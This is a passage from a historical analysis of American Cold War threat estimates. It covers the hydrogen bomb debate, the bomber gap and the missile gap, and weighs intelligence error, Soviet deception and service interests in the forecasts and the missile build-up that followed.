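York argued that a few months' difference would have mattered little because a country usually needs several years to go from a first test to a large number of weapons, and American factories could produce more. The United States would also have had its 500-kiloton atomic bombs. York estimated that the first Soviet superbomb would have yielded about 3 megatons, a fifth as much as a 15-megaton American one. By the two-thirds rule, a little over three 500-kiloton bombs would have damaged as large an area as one such Soviet bomb.

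Strauss had argued the opposite, writing later that if the United States had waited for a successful Soviet test, there was "no reason to believe" that it would have had time to catch up. Bundy calls this "almost surely nonsense", but Strauss's argument is a better objection to York's method than to his conclusion. York's worst plausible case uses the real date of the Soviet test, which nobody knew in 1950. Officials had just seen a forecast miss by nearly four years, so they had reason to fear a much earlier date. York's point about retaliation is stronger because it does not depend on when the Soviet Union succeeded.

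York's most probable case is also open to doubt. He suggested that Soviet scientists may have learned about the American design by analysing fallout from the 1952 test, but they later claimed to have bungled that analysis. Also, the crucial American idea came to Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam while scientists were finishing calculations for a 1951 fusion experiment, which was a response to the Soviet atomic test. Without that work, Teller and Ulam might not have had the idea so soon.

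Bundy finds York convincing "technically, but not politically". He thinks any president would have suffered severe political damage if the United States had held back and the Soviet Union had then appeared to make a breakthrough. If he is right, the lead the United States needed depended partly on how voters would react to a Soviet success, even one that left the United States able to retaliate.

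Bundy thinks that Truman chose correctly between the options he was given, but that his advisers missed another. The United States could have built on Fermi and Rabi's proposal by offering a ban on testing fusion weapons. Neither side could be sure its weapon worked without a test, and a large test could be detected from outside the country. Each side could therefore have based its restraint on whether the other had tested, without having to estimate its progress. It is unknown whether Stalin would have agreed, and Bundy finds no sign that the Soviet government ever hesitated to pursue the weapon.

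### The Moscow air display and the forecasts

The next argument was about aircraft that could carry these bombs between continents. In February 1954 the magazine *Aviation Week* reported on a new Soviet jet bomber, the Bison. At the Moscow air display in July 1955, Soviet commanders made a small number of bombers look like a large fleet. In the most common account, ten Bisons flew past the reviewing stand, turned round out of sight and came back with eight more, so foreign observers counted 28. Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, writes in *The Bomber Gap* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) that ten aircraft flew past six times, which would make 60.

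American analysts could not see inside Soviet factories, so they estimated bomber production from the aircraft on show, the floor space of the plants and the rate at which such plants might build bombers. Multiplying these together, they forecast about 800 heavy bombers by 1960. Almost all of that figure came from the assumed production rate. Going from 28 bombers to 800 in five years required building about 13 a month. At two a month, the Soviet Union would have had about 150, roughly the number it did have.

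How far Soviet deception was to blame depends on which version of the display is correct. If we crudely assume that the forecast was proportional to the number of bombers seen, correcting the count from 28 to 18 would cut the forecast from 800 to about 510, still more than three times too high. Correcting the count from 60 to 10 would cut the forecast to about 130, in which case deception could explain the entire error.

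National Intelligence Estimates from 1955 to 1957 projected a Soviet force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers, according to Garthoff. Estimators also expected a large fleet of tankers to refuel Soviet medium bombers, which could not otherwise reach the United States and return. In 1954 they forecast 850 tankers, although the Soviet air force had never refuelled an aircraft in flight. The November 1957 estimate lowered the near-term projection to 150 to 250 heavy bombers by 1958, but still projected growth to around 600 in the 1960s.

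| Forecast | Number forecast | Most the Soviet Union had | American comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, forecasts of 1955–57 | 700–800 | 150, plus 50 fitted as tankers | almost 750 B-52s built in all |
| Heavy bombers by 1958, forecast of November 1957 | 150–250 | 150, plus 50 fitted as tankers | almost 750 B-52s built in all |
| Tankers by 1959, forecast of 1954 | 850 | about 70 | – |
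| Tankers by 1960–61, forecast of 1956 | 350–400 | about 70 | – |

The United States built about as many heavy bombers as it had expected the Soviet Union to build. Garthoff blames the forecasts partly on mistaken assumptions about what the Soviet armed forces required, and the resemblance suggests that analysts based those assumptions on American requirements. Soviet planners built far more medium bombers than American analysts expected. The Bison was a disappointment because it had a range of about 8,000 kilometres and no bases near the United States where it could land.

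### The Symington hearings and the U-2

Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat with presidential ambitions who had been the first Secretary of the Air Force, held three months of hearings on air power in 1956. According to Krepon, the hearings ended with the conclusion that the Soviet Union already had more "B-52 class" bombers than the United States and would gain strategic superiority in the air between 1958 and 1960 unless the Air Force got more money. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, stated a projection as fact when he testified of the Soviet Union that "from 1958 on, he is stronger than we are".

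Counting only bombers of the B-52 class also made the American position look worse. The United States built more than 2,000 B-47s, a shorter-range jet bomber that could reach Soviet targets from bases abroad or by refuelling in the air. Like the British government when it compared only dreadnoughts in 1909, the senators used a measure that left out most of their own side's strength. The B-52 was newer and would matter more in future, but the United States would have used both aircraft to respond to an attack in 1958.

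President Dwight Eisenhower doubted that the bomber gap existed and wanted to avoid budget deficits, but he could not disprove the gap. In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than he had requested, and the Air Force accelerated its B-52 programme. The B-47s are weaker evidence of the scare's effects, since the Air Force had ordered most of them before the scare began.

Eisenhower had approved a high-altitude spy plane, the U-2, partly to settle the question. It began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956. By one account, the flights at first made the error worse. On 9 July a pilot photographed 30 Bisons at an airfield, apparently near Leningrad, and analysts multiplied that figure by the number of Soviet bomber bases, not realising that the 30 were the entire Bison force. The pilot later named a different base, so the details of this account are uncertain.

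More photographs, together with a CIA study of Soviet aircraft factories, brought the estimates down by 1958. That April, Sherman Kent, head of the CIA's estimates office, reported that Bison production seemed to be winding down. The Air Force was not convinced, and in May it suggested that the missing bombers might be coming from factories at Kuybyshev, Kazan and Irkutsk and going to bases that the U-2 had not yet covered. A British pilot photographed the Kuybyshev factory in December 1959 and found no sign of them. On the same flight he photographed a missile test range, which was by then the more pressing concern.

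### Bureaucratic interest and the question of motive

In the 1950s, Garthoff explains, the Army, Navy and Air Force each had primary responsibility for intelligence in its own field. Air Force officers therefore estimated the size of the Soviet bomber force, and the Air Force also asked Congress for the bombers to match it. An officer choosing between two plausible production rates had a professional reason to prefer the higher one, and his superiors had little reason to question that choice.

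Garthoff reports that the CIA at first joined the other agencies in accepting the Air Force's bomber projections, even though the other services competed for the same budget and should have had a motive to expose an inflated estimate. By the test set out earlier, this counts against the bureaucratic explanation, because agencies with no bombers to buy endorsed the same high figures. But their agreement was not independent evidence, because they had few sources of their own on Soviet aircraft. The Navy could also expect the Air Force to defer to it on submarines if it deferred to the Air Force on bombers. Garthoff describes Army and Navy intelligence as estimating far below the Air Force only later, for missiles.

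The other errors on his list, most of which the military services introduced, give the theory mixed support. Estimates were too high for submarines and aircraft carriers, which concerned the Navy, and for all-weather fighters, which concerned the Air Force. But service interest cannot explain why estimates were too low for medium bombers, which also concerned the Air Force, or for Soviet ground forces in the early 1950s, when a higher figure would have helped the American Army.

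Other evidence suggests that the Air Force wanted more bombers regardless of the Soviet threat. In January 1948, years before the Bison appeared, a presidential commission on air policy called for 120 more bombers than Truman thought advisable. The Air Force also accepted more spending on air defence only grudgingly, though fighters and radar were an obvious response to an attack by hundreds of Soviet bombers. But its leaders had sincerely concluded from the Second World War that defences could not stop a bomber force, and that the threat of retaliation was better protection.

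Honest error and Soviet deception are enough to explain how the bomber gap began. Analysts had little information, the Soviets staged the air display to mislead them, and they had recently underestimated the Soviet atomic project. Bureaucratic interest is more convincing as an explanation of 1958, when the CIA and the Air Force disagreed about whether the bombers existed. The Air Force, which had a bomber programme to defend, was slower to drop the claim that they did. Even then, it named places where the bombers might be and asked for photographs, which is hard to reconcile with deliberate exaggeration.

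The deception also worked against the Soviet Union. Krepon calls such displays "deterrence on the cheap", but this one helped the American Air Force obtain more bombers while the Soviet Union was building few.

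## The missile gap, 1957–1961

American analysts were still lowering their forecasts of Soviet bombers when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based missile able to reach the other superpower's territory. It announced the test on 26 August 1957, and on 4 October it put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. For the next four years many Americans believed that a missile gap favoured the Soviet Union. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of declassified studies, Bird and Bird conclude that the gap favoured the United States by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

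### The forecasts of 1957 and 1958

Before the Soviet tests, the intelligence agencies had expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. By 11 December 1957, they expected them between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957).

The analysts set out their reasoning the same month in a special NIE, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They knew of four launches from a new test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, two of which had put satellites into orbit. The second satellite reportedly weighed 1,120 pounds. They used that weight to estimate how powerful the rocket might be, and so how far it could carry a warhead. They expected a missile with a range of about 5,500 nautical miles that would work about half the time. Its warheads would land within five nautical miles of the target about half the time.

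US intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union would probably have up to ten prototype missiles ready by mid-1959. They estimated that it could deploy 100 missiles about a year after that, and 500 missiles two or at most three years after the first ten. The figure of ten was a judgement about what the Soviet Union would do, while the larger figures were estimates of how fast its factories and builders could work. The agencies said they had arbitrarily chosen 500 missiles as the definition of a "substantial operational capability".

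Two officers dissented on points other than the numbers. The Army's intelligence chief expected the missile to have a shorter range at first. The Joint Staff's deputy director for intelligence thought the first two launches had mainly been satellite tests and that the Soviet Union had not yet begun flight tests of a specific ICBM. If he was right, the agencies were forecasting 500 missiles of a type the Soviet Union had not yet flight-tested. He was probably too sceptical, since the missile, which the Americans named the SS-6, was real and also served as the main Soviet space rocket.

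In August 1958 the agencies moved their forecast for the first ten Soviet missiles to some time in 1959 but kept the same intervals, which gave 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. In this estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, the agencies admitted that they had "no direct evidence" of Soviet preparations to produce or deploy ICBMs. They added in footnotes to both figures that the numbers "do not represent an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles".

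Few readers seem to have heeded the footnotes, and the main text did not encourage them to. In the same paragraph, the agencies wrote that Soviet planners intended to have a sizeable ICBM force "at the earliest practicable date". Anyone who combined that judgement with the capacity figures would conclude that the Soviet Union was going to build 500 missiles as fast as it could. The confusion between what a rival could build and what it would build therefore began in the estimates, before any politician quoted them.

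The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, argues that the figure of 500 began as an estimate of bombers. American targeting studies had suggested that the Soviet Union would need about 500 intercontinental bombers to attack everything analysts assumed it wanted to destroy. When those bombers did not appear, Air Force intelligence kept the number and applied it to ICBMs. The bomber forecasts that Garthoff cites were higher, at 700 to 800, so the match may be less exact than Kaplan suggests. But his account would explain why the agencies had a round number ready when they had almost no information about Soviet missile production.

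### How the agencies came to disagree

The agencies finished their next major estimate in February 1960. They now counted missiles on launchers instead of all missiles, because a missile in a warehouse could not take part in a surprise attack. They based the low end of their range on the output of one factory and the high end on two. Army and Navy intelligence preferred the low end. The Air Force's intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, accepted that the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme, but he thought it wanted decisive military superiority and would therefore build many more missiles after mid-1961.

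By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on a range, and they printed three forecasts with 36 dissenting footnotes. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give the forecasts for mid-1961 as 150 from the CIA, 200 from the Air Force and 50 from the Army and Navy. In June 1961 all four lowered their figures for that summer, but by very different amounts.

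| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1958, Soviet capacity (missiles) | 100 during 1960 | 500 during 1961 or 1962 | 500 | – |
| February 1960, agreed range | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | – | 150 | – | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 35 | 200 | – | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | a few | 50 | – | 200 |
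| June 1961, main estimate | – | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, State Department | – | 75–125 | 150–300 | 200–450 |
| June 1961, Air Force | – | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | – | a few | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| September 1961, main estimate | – | 10–25 | – | – |
| **Actual Soviet launchers** | **4** | **4** | **38** | **91** |
| American ICBMs, as planned in the late 1950s | 24 by 1960 | 65 by 1961 | – | – |

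The actual Soviet figures in the table come from a later CIA analysis of the whole programme, while the American row shows planned numbers rather than missiles in service. The Arms Control Association gives an even lower Soviet count of two ICBMs deployed at the end of 1960. It dates the first American ICBM to September 1959 and the first Soviet one to January 1960, and finds that the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

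All the forecasts made in 1960 for the following summer were too high, the Army's and Navy's by a factor of more than 12 and the CIA's by a factor of nearly 40. If poor information had been the only problem, some of the estimates should have been too low. The estimates were not independent, because all the agencies worked from the same limited evidence, and this makes it likely that they also shared a mistaken assumption. The range of 50 to 200 showed how much the agencies disagreed but not how wrong they could all be.

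Bureaucratic interest helps explain the order of the agencies' estimates of the Soviet ICBM force. The Air Force, which wanted a large ICBM force of its own, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The Air Force also revised its forecast less in response to new evidence. Between February 1960 and June 1961, the midpoint of the main forecast for mid-1963 fell from 400 to 225, while the Air Force's forecast fell only from 640 to 550. But bureaucratic interest does not fully explain the overestimates, because the CIA had no missiles to buy and its figures were also much too high.

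The Army and Navy also had a motive, and Kaplan reports that this was one reason few people in the CIA or the Air Force took their estimates seriously. Another reason was that the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The Navy's low figure may have come as much from this habit of doubting Soviet abilities as from a better reading of the evidence on missiles.

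### The Gaither Report and the vulnerability of American bombers

President Eisenhower had asked a committee of outside experts for advice on early warning and on protecting civilians from nuclear attack. The committee finished its secret report, usually called the Gaither Report after its first chairman, in November 1957, a month after Sputnik, and newspapers were soon discussing it. In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a panel discussion among historians, Kaplan says the committee warned of a year of maximum danger, which he recalls as 1961. In that year, Soviet missiles might destroy so many American bombers on the ground that the United States could not retaliate in strength.

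Most of the bombers belonged to the Strategic Air Command and stood at a limited number of bases. In September 1957 an Air Force panel had imagined an attack with three missiles aimed at each base. On the December 1957 figures, a missile had a one in two chance of working and, if it worked, a one in two chance of landing within five nautical miles of its target, which gave it a one in four chance overall. The chance that at least one of three missiles would succeed was 58 per cent (1 − 0.75³). Raising this to 90 per cent would take eight missiles per base, so 100 missiles would be enough for only 12 bases. According to Kaplan, however, the agencies concluded that 100 ICBMs could demolish almost all the bases. They may have expected more accurate missiles or thought that a large warhead could wreck an airfield from more than five miles away.

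Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, made this argument publicly in January 1959. His article "The Delicate Balance of Terror" argued that deterrence depended on how much of the American force would survive a first strike, not on how the two sides' missiles compared. This is a sensible measure of deterrence, but it makes an overestimate of the rival more damaging. In the restraint rule, a higher figure for Soviet missiles had previously raised only E. On Wohlstetter's measure it also lowered A, because more Soviet missiles would leave fewer American bombers intact.

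RAND's analysts tried to allow for error. They had seen a forecast of 500 Soviet ICBMs, but they repeated their calculations with 250 and even 150 and found that the bombers were still in danger. After the 1958 estimate, however, the CIA stopped sending National Intelligence Estimates to contractors, and RAND received its figures only from the Air Force. Its analysts did not know that other agencies were forecasting 50 ICBMs, too few to threaten the bomber force, so they never tested their conclusion against a number that low.

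### Too few tests and no visible missiles

The first sign that the forecasts were wrong was a shortage of test flights. The United States could detect Soviet launches with radar in Turkey and other equipment, and by the summer of 1958 the CIA had counted only six ICBM tests. Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, had found that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was reliable. Colonel Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, reasoned that the Soviet Union must have carried out more than six tests if it was going to have 100 missiles within two years. He concluded that someone in the CIA was hiding the other tests from its director, Allen Dulles.

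The other possibility was that the CIA had counted the tests correctly and the forecast was wrong. An Air Force colonel who looked into Lanphier's claim for Dulles found nothing to support it. One possible explanation was that Lanphier's informants had also counted tests of shorter-range missiles. But Dulles and his staff took months to give up the forecast, partly because they had nothing to replace it with.

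In November 1958 a panel of missile experts under Laurence Hyland, of Hughes Aircraft, expected the Soviet Union to carry out another 20 to 30 tests by the following July, but it had carried out only 15 by late August. The panel decided the Soviet programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, although most of its members came from companies and services that built missiles and might have gained from a more alarming conclusion. The panel still thought the Soviet Union could have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

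There were no visible launch sites either. CIA analysts asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles and worked out that 500 operational ICBMs would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, but nobody had seen anything of the kind. In April 1960 an interagency group finished examining about 95 suspected launch sites, many from a list the Air Force had been reluctant to share. The group could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam. It classed four other places as possible, including Plesetsk in northern Russia, where the Soviet Union was building its SS-6 base.

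The U-2 spy planes could not settle the matter because they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Suppose they had covered a fifth of the land where ICBMs might be. A single launch site would have an 80 per cent chance of escaping notice, while ten sites scattered at random would have a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, chance of all escaping notice. Finding nothing would therefore favour one site over ten by about seven to one. But an analyst who initially thought ten sites nine times as likely as one would still think ten slightly more likely. If the planes had covered three-fifths of the land, finding nothing would favour one site by about 3,800 to one, and almost any analyst would have to accept that one was more likely.

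This reasoning assumes that a camera flying over a missile site would reveal it, which intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command denied. Kaplan describes briefings in which they showed photographs of barn silos and medieval monasteries and said the Soviet Union was hiding missiles there. For anyone who believed this, photographs showing no missiles were not evidence against a large Soviet force, no matter how many were taken.

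Eisenhower also limited the U-2 flights. They violated Soviet airspace and drew Soviet protests, and he hoped to negotiate on arms control, so he stopped them for 16 months at the height of the controversy. He later allowed them again, and on 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers. Powers was on his way to photograph Plesetsk and another suspected missile site, and his capture ended the flights over the Soviet Union.

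### Khrushchev's bluff

In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. According to the Arms Control Association, he also boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he answered that the number of missiles mattered less than Americans' belief in Soviet power. In June 1959 two of the CIA's leading missile analysts accepted that mass production had begun.

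The historian Timothy Naftali told an audience at the JFK Library that Soviet records show that the leadership weighed missiles against housing. In late 1959 Khrushchev decided to spend less on the armed forces and more on consumers. He put his hopes in strategic missiles that would take several years to develop, and bluffed in the meantime because he feared that the United States would exploit Soviet weakness. John Prados, another historian on the panel, added that an American officer on the Joint Chiefs' staff was selling secrets to the Soviet Union and had access to the National Intelligence Estimates. Khrushchev may therefore have known how well the bluff was working.

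The Soviet Union had reason to wait for a better missile before deploying many. The SS-6 weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed a huge launch installation and used a very cold liquid propellant that could not stay in the missile for long. It was good for launching satellites but was a poor weapon, and the Soviet Union was already developing two replacements, the SS-7 and SS-8. American analysts did not know that the Soviet Union had decided to deploy only a few SS-6s, and they inferred from its continued testing that it would deploy many.

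The intelligence agencies acknowledged that they had little evidence that the Soviet Union was mass-producing missiles. In the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, from about 1960, they wrote that an "exhaustive re-examination" had not established a production rate or identified any operational unit outside the test range. They inferred mass production from tests that had begun in 1957, had generally gone well and had become more frequent in 1959. In June 1961 the CIA (1961) warned that analysts could learn only a limited amount from American experience, because large missiles were new to both countries and the Soviet Union might not plan to use them in the same way.

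### How the United States found the answer

Eisenhower had approved a secret reconnaissance satellite, Corona, in February 1958. The first 13 attempts returned no pictures. The fourteenth, in August 1960, brought back 20 pounds of film with more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The photographs were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. A mission in December 1960 photographed Plesetsk.

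On 24 October 1960 a new missile exploded at Tyuratam and killed a large number of people, including the commander of the Soviet missile forces. Moscow Radio reported that he had died in an air crash. CIA analysts noticed an unusual number of flights to the range, followed by a three-month halt in launches. Test flights in early 1961 confirmed that the Soviet Union was working on a different ICBM, the SS-7. This undermined the high forecasts, which assumed that the Soviet Union would build hundreds of SS-6s. It had little reason to do so if it was about to replace them.

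Colonel Oleg Penkovskiy of Soviet military intelligence offered his services to the United States and Britain in August 1960. When their officers first met him, in April 1961, he said that the large missile force Khrushchev claimed hardly existed, although he warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. One spy could be mistaken or planted, and U.S. intelligence agencies were still cautious in their June 1961 estimate, writing that they could not tell whether they had found so few missiles because their coverage was poor or because few existed.

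Corona photographs from June and July 1961 revealed two early-stage sites for the newer missiles and showed that many other suspected sites were not missile sites. The Hyland panel met again in early September and concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 operational launch pads. On 21 September the agencies announced a "sharp downward revision" in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, and put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Only the Air Force still expected the Soviet Union to deploy more SS-6s while waiting for the new missiles.

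In just over a year, the main estimate of Soviet missiles for the summer of 1961 fell from 150 to no more than 25, because analysts could at last see where the missiles would have been. This is strong evidence that uncertain intelligence was a real cause of the missile gap. Even the low end of the new range was more than twice the true figure of four, so the analysts had still allowed for missiles they might have missed.

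### The same evidence in London

The raw information that British and American intelligence agencies received about Soviet missiles was much the same, and possibly identical, but the British estimates of the Soviet ICBM force were more accurate. Neither country had secret knowledge of Soviet production that the other lacked, so the difference must have come largely from the analysts' assumptions.

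Kaplan told the JFK Library audience that nearly everyone in American intelligence believed the Soviet Union wanted to be able to disarm the United States in a first strike. This belief was especially hard to give up, and it had survived when the expected Soviet bombers did not appear, because missiles offered another way to carry out the same plan. A dozen missiles could not disarm the United States, so CIA analysts whose evidence pointed to very low numbers were reluctant to report them and settled on 40 or 50 instead.

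But British analysts were not simply better at their work, since for most of the period they did poorly on medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Britain but not the United States. The evidence on these missiles was much better than the evidence on ICBMs. By the end of 1957, the CIA had counted about 100 tests of a missile with a range of 700 nautical miles, but knew of only four launches that might have involved an ICBM. The Americans did better than the British on the shorter-range missiles, and in September 1961 they found that the new information "strongly supports" their estimate of medium-range strength.

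Analysts in each country made assumptions that suited one class of missile better than the other, and both intelligence services were slow to change their minds. Where there were few facts, as with the ICBMs, the accuracy of an estimate could depend on its assumptions, but nobody at the time could tell which assumptions were good. A second opinion from an ally would still have been valuable to American planners, if only to show that the same evidence was compatible with a much smaller Soviet force.

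### What the politicians knew

Senator Stuart Symington, who had led the campaign over the bomber gap, heard about the missing missile tests from Lanphier, his former assistant. Dulles briefed Symington three times in July and August 1958, twice with Lanphier present, and told him that the Soviet Union had tested only six ICBMs. Symington did not believe it. On 29 August he gave Eisenhower a letter claiming that the intelligence agencies were misleading the president. Symington had presidential ambitions, and Lanphier's employer hoped to sell more missiles. But the official forecast of 500 was inconsistent with six tests, although the two men drew the wrong conclusion from this.

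Eisenhower told Symington only that the senator's informants could not know everything that senior officials knew. He told no one in Congress about the U-2 or the radar in Turkey. Revealing the flights would have meant admitting that the United States was violating Soviet airspace, and would probably have ended their use as a source of intelligence. It might not have convinced his critics either, since the photographs could not prove that there were no missiles. Eisenhower had reason to doubt the missile gap because he had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the predicted Soviet bombers, and learned that those forecasts had depended on production rates and a second factory that analysts had assumed.

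Eisenhower's officials then made their case harder to believe. In 1959 the Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, told Congress that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said that there was no gap, because the intelligence agencies were now estimating what the Soviet Union would probably do instead of what it could do. The new method was better, but the opposition suspected that the administration had changed the measure in an election year to get a smaller number. On 29 January Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a closed hearing by demanding to know why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". The CIA director, Allen Dulles, replied that his agency also had more evidence than before. He acknowledged that Air Force intelligence expected a considerably larger Soviet force, particularly after 1962.

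Kaplan writes that no senator knew of the wide disagreement among the agencies and that most Democrats had heard only the Air Force's figures. Senators probably did not know about the low Army and Navy forecasts. But Symington questioned Dulles at that hearing, so by early 1960 he at least had been told that the Air Force's view was not generally shared.

John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1958 Senate re-election campaign and made it a theme of his campaign for president. He was sometimes careful. In one speech he was open about planning for the worst case, saying that he wanted to avoid conflicting claims about dates and numbers, and that in an age of uncertainty "I want us to err on the side of security". In October 1960, however, he told a television interviewer that the Soviet Union was "going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s, and did not mention any uncertainty.

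Kennedy's forecast was wrong, but the best estimate available at the time, the CIA's, was nearly as alarming. The CIA projected 150 Soviet launchers in mid-1961, against the 65 Atlas missiles that the United States had planned for that year. The Arms Control Association notes that Kennedy preferred the Air Force's numbers to what administration officials said in open and closed hearings. It does not regard his figures as his main fault, since the intelligence agencies had supplied estimates that they later lowered. He still presented an uncertain forecast as fact, which fits the definition of threat inflation.

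Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, told reporters at a background briefing in February 1961 that there was no missile gap. Newspapers soon carried the story, but the White House disowned it and Kennedy said it was too early to judge. McNamara was right, but the intelligence agencies still held to their official August 1960 forecast for that summer and did not lower it until June.

The columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to spread alarm about the gap, revealed the main finding of the agencies' new estimate in *The Washington Post* on 25 September 1961, four days after they finished it. He reported that the highest official figure for Soviet ICBMs had fallen from about 200 to "well under 50", too few for a surprise attack on the United States.

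Kennedy later discussed the missile gap with McNamara in a conversation he secretly recorded. McNamara blamed the "myth" on emotional but patriotic people in the Pentagon. Kennedy joked that he was one of the patriotic and misguided men who had spread it. In the spring of 1963 he asked his adviser McGeorge Bundy for a study of how the mistake happened.

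## The American build-up after the missile gap was disproved, 1961–1968

The September 1961 estimate of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers gave American leaders good evidence that they had a large lead, but they kept building. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 solid-fuelled Minuteman ICBMs in underground silos and 41 submarines carrying 656 Polaris missiles. Even the Gaither committee, which had feared a disarming Soviet attack, had recommended only 600 ICBMs, according to the U.S. Air Force's *ICBM Force Objectives* (1958).

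### The Gilpatric speech

On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy at the Pentagon, compared American and Soviet military strength in a speech to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia. President Kennedy and the State Department had approved the speech, according to Time's *Our Real Strength*. In *Address by Roswell L. Gilpatric, Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1961), Gilpatric said that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to believe the Kremlin's boasts. He said a Soviet nuclear attack would be "an act of self-destruction" and claimed that the United States could do at least as much damage after a surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. By that claim, American forces met Wohlstetter's test, which judged a force by what would survive a first strike.

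Gilpatric later said that the speech had two purposes, one concerning Soviet pressure on Berlin and the other America's NATO allies (the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986)). He told the broadcaster WGBH that by February or March 1961 he and his colleagues had concluded that the gap favoured the United States in missiles, megatons, reliability and accuracy. If he remembered correctly, the officials who set the size of the force already knew that the United States was ahead.

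### How McNamara arrived at 1,000 missiles

Part of the build-up came before the evidence was conclusive. Six Polaris submarines were on duty when Kennedy took office, and in March 1961 he announced a plan for 29, with 464 missiles, as Shapley recounts in *Promise and Power*, her biography of McNamara. By the autumn the government also had 600 Minuteman missiles on order. Kennedy, McNamara and President Johnson afterwards added 400 Minuteman missiles and 12 submarines with another 192 missiles, and these additions are the better test of how they responded to the evidence.

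In September 1961, the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended 900 Minuteman missiles in silos by mid-1967 and 1,100 by mid-1969. The Air Force wanted 2,300 by mid-1967, plus 300 mobile ones. General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, wanted 10,000. McNamara calculated that the services' plans would cost about $10 billion more than his over five years.

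| Recommended purchase, fiscal year 1963 | Minuteman missiles in silos | Polaris missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 600 | 0 |
| Navy and Marine Corps | at most 100 | 160 |
| Army | at most 100 | 96 |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | at most 300 | 96 |
| Joint Chiefs together | 300 | 128 |
| McNamara | 100 | 96 |

The services' requests are strong evidence of bureaucratic interest. The Air Force and the Navy each asked for the most missiles of the type it operated, while the Army, which operated neither, chose the same numbers as McNamara. The chiefs jointly recommended more of both missiles than McNamara did.

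General Curtis LeMay, then head of the Air Force, protested that cuts this far below the services' requests were unjustified. In his *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* (1961), he complained that McNamara rejected "minimum deterrence" (a force able only to destroy Soviet cities in retaliation) but proposed something close to it.

McNamara compared the two plans by calculating what each force could destroy after a well-executed Soviet attack. Under his pessimistic assumptions for 1967, either force would destroy 68 per cent of the industrial floor space in the 170 largest Soviet cities. He concluded that the services' extra missiles would add "very little" destruction.

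He was right about cities, but his own figures showed large differences between the two forces against military targets. In the same pessimistic case, his force would destroy 43 per cent of the unprotected Soviet ICBM sites and the services' force 97 per cent. Neither force would destroy many hardened silos. On median assumptions, his would destroy 7 per cent of them and the services' 25 per cent. Each new Soviet silo would also give the Air Force a reason to ask for at least one more missile, so a plan to destroy Soviet weapons set no natural limit on the number of American missiles.

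In 1962 McNamara publicly adopted such a plan, known as counterforce. Shapley writes that the services used it to justify larger forces just as McNamara was realising that the build-up had to stop. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists this use of counterforce among his reasons for turning away from it.

General Maxwell Taylor, the president's military representative, summarised the views of Kennedy's advisers in his *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*. McNamara's analysis had convinced all of them that the country did not need a larger force than he proposed, but most thought his numbers exceeded what "purely military grounds" could justify, especially after the latest intelligence. They asked whether 29 submarines threatening about 150 Soviet cities might do instead of 41 threatening 200. Jerome Wiesner, the science adviser, thought a few hundred land-based missiles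 would be enough.

Taylor's memorandum also gave a political reason for caution about smaller forces. Many Americans seemed to believe that security required "ever-increasing" missile forces, and the administration would have to persuade them that it was approaching the number it needed. According to a later account by the journalist David Halberstam, McNamara agreed that fewer missiles would do but said 950 was the lowest number he could take to Congress and survive. The account is second-hand, but it fits the concerns that the advisers wrote down at the time.

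Kennedy also had doubts. On 5 December 1962, he argued that the weapons were good only for deterrence and that the country already had enough for that. He then said, "I don't see quite why we're building as many as we're building," in a recording transcribed in the National Security Archive's *Meeting on the Defense Budget*. But at the same meeting he worried about what would happen if the United States fell behind, according to AccessWDUN's *Tapes* (2002).

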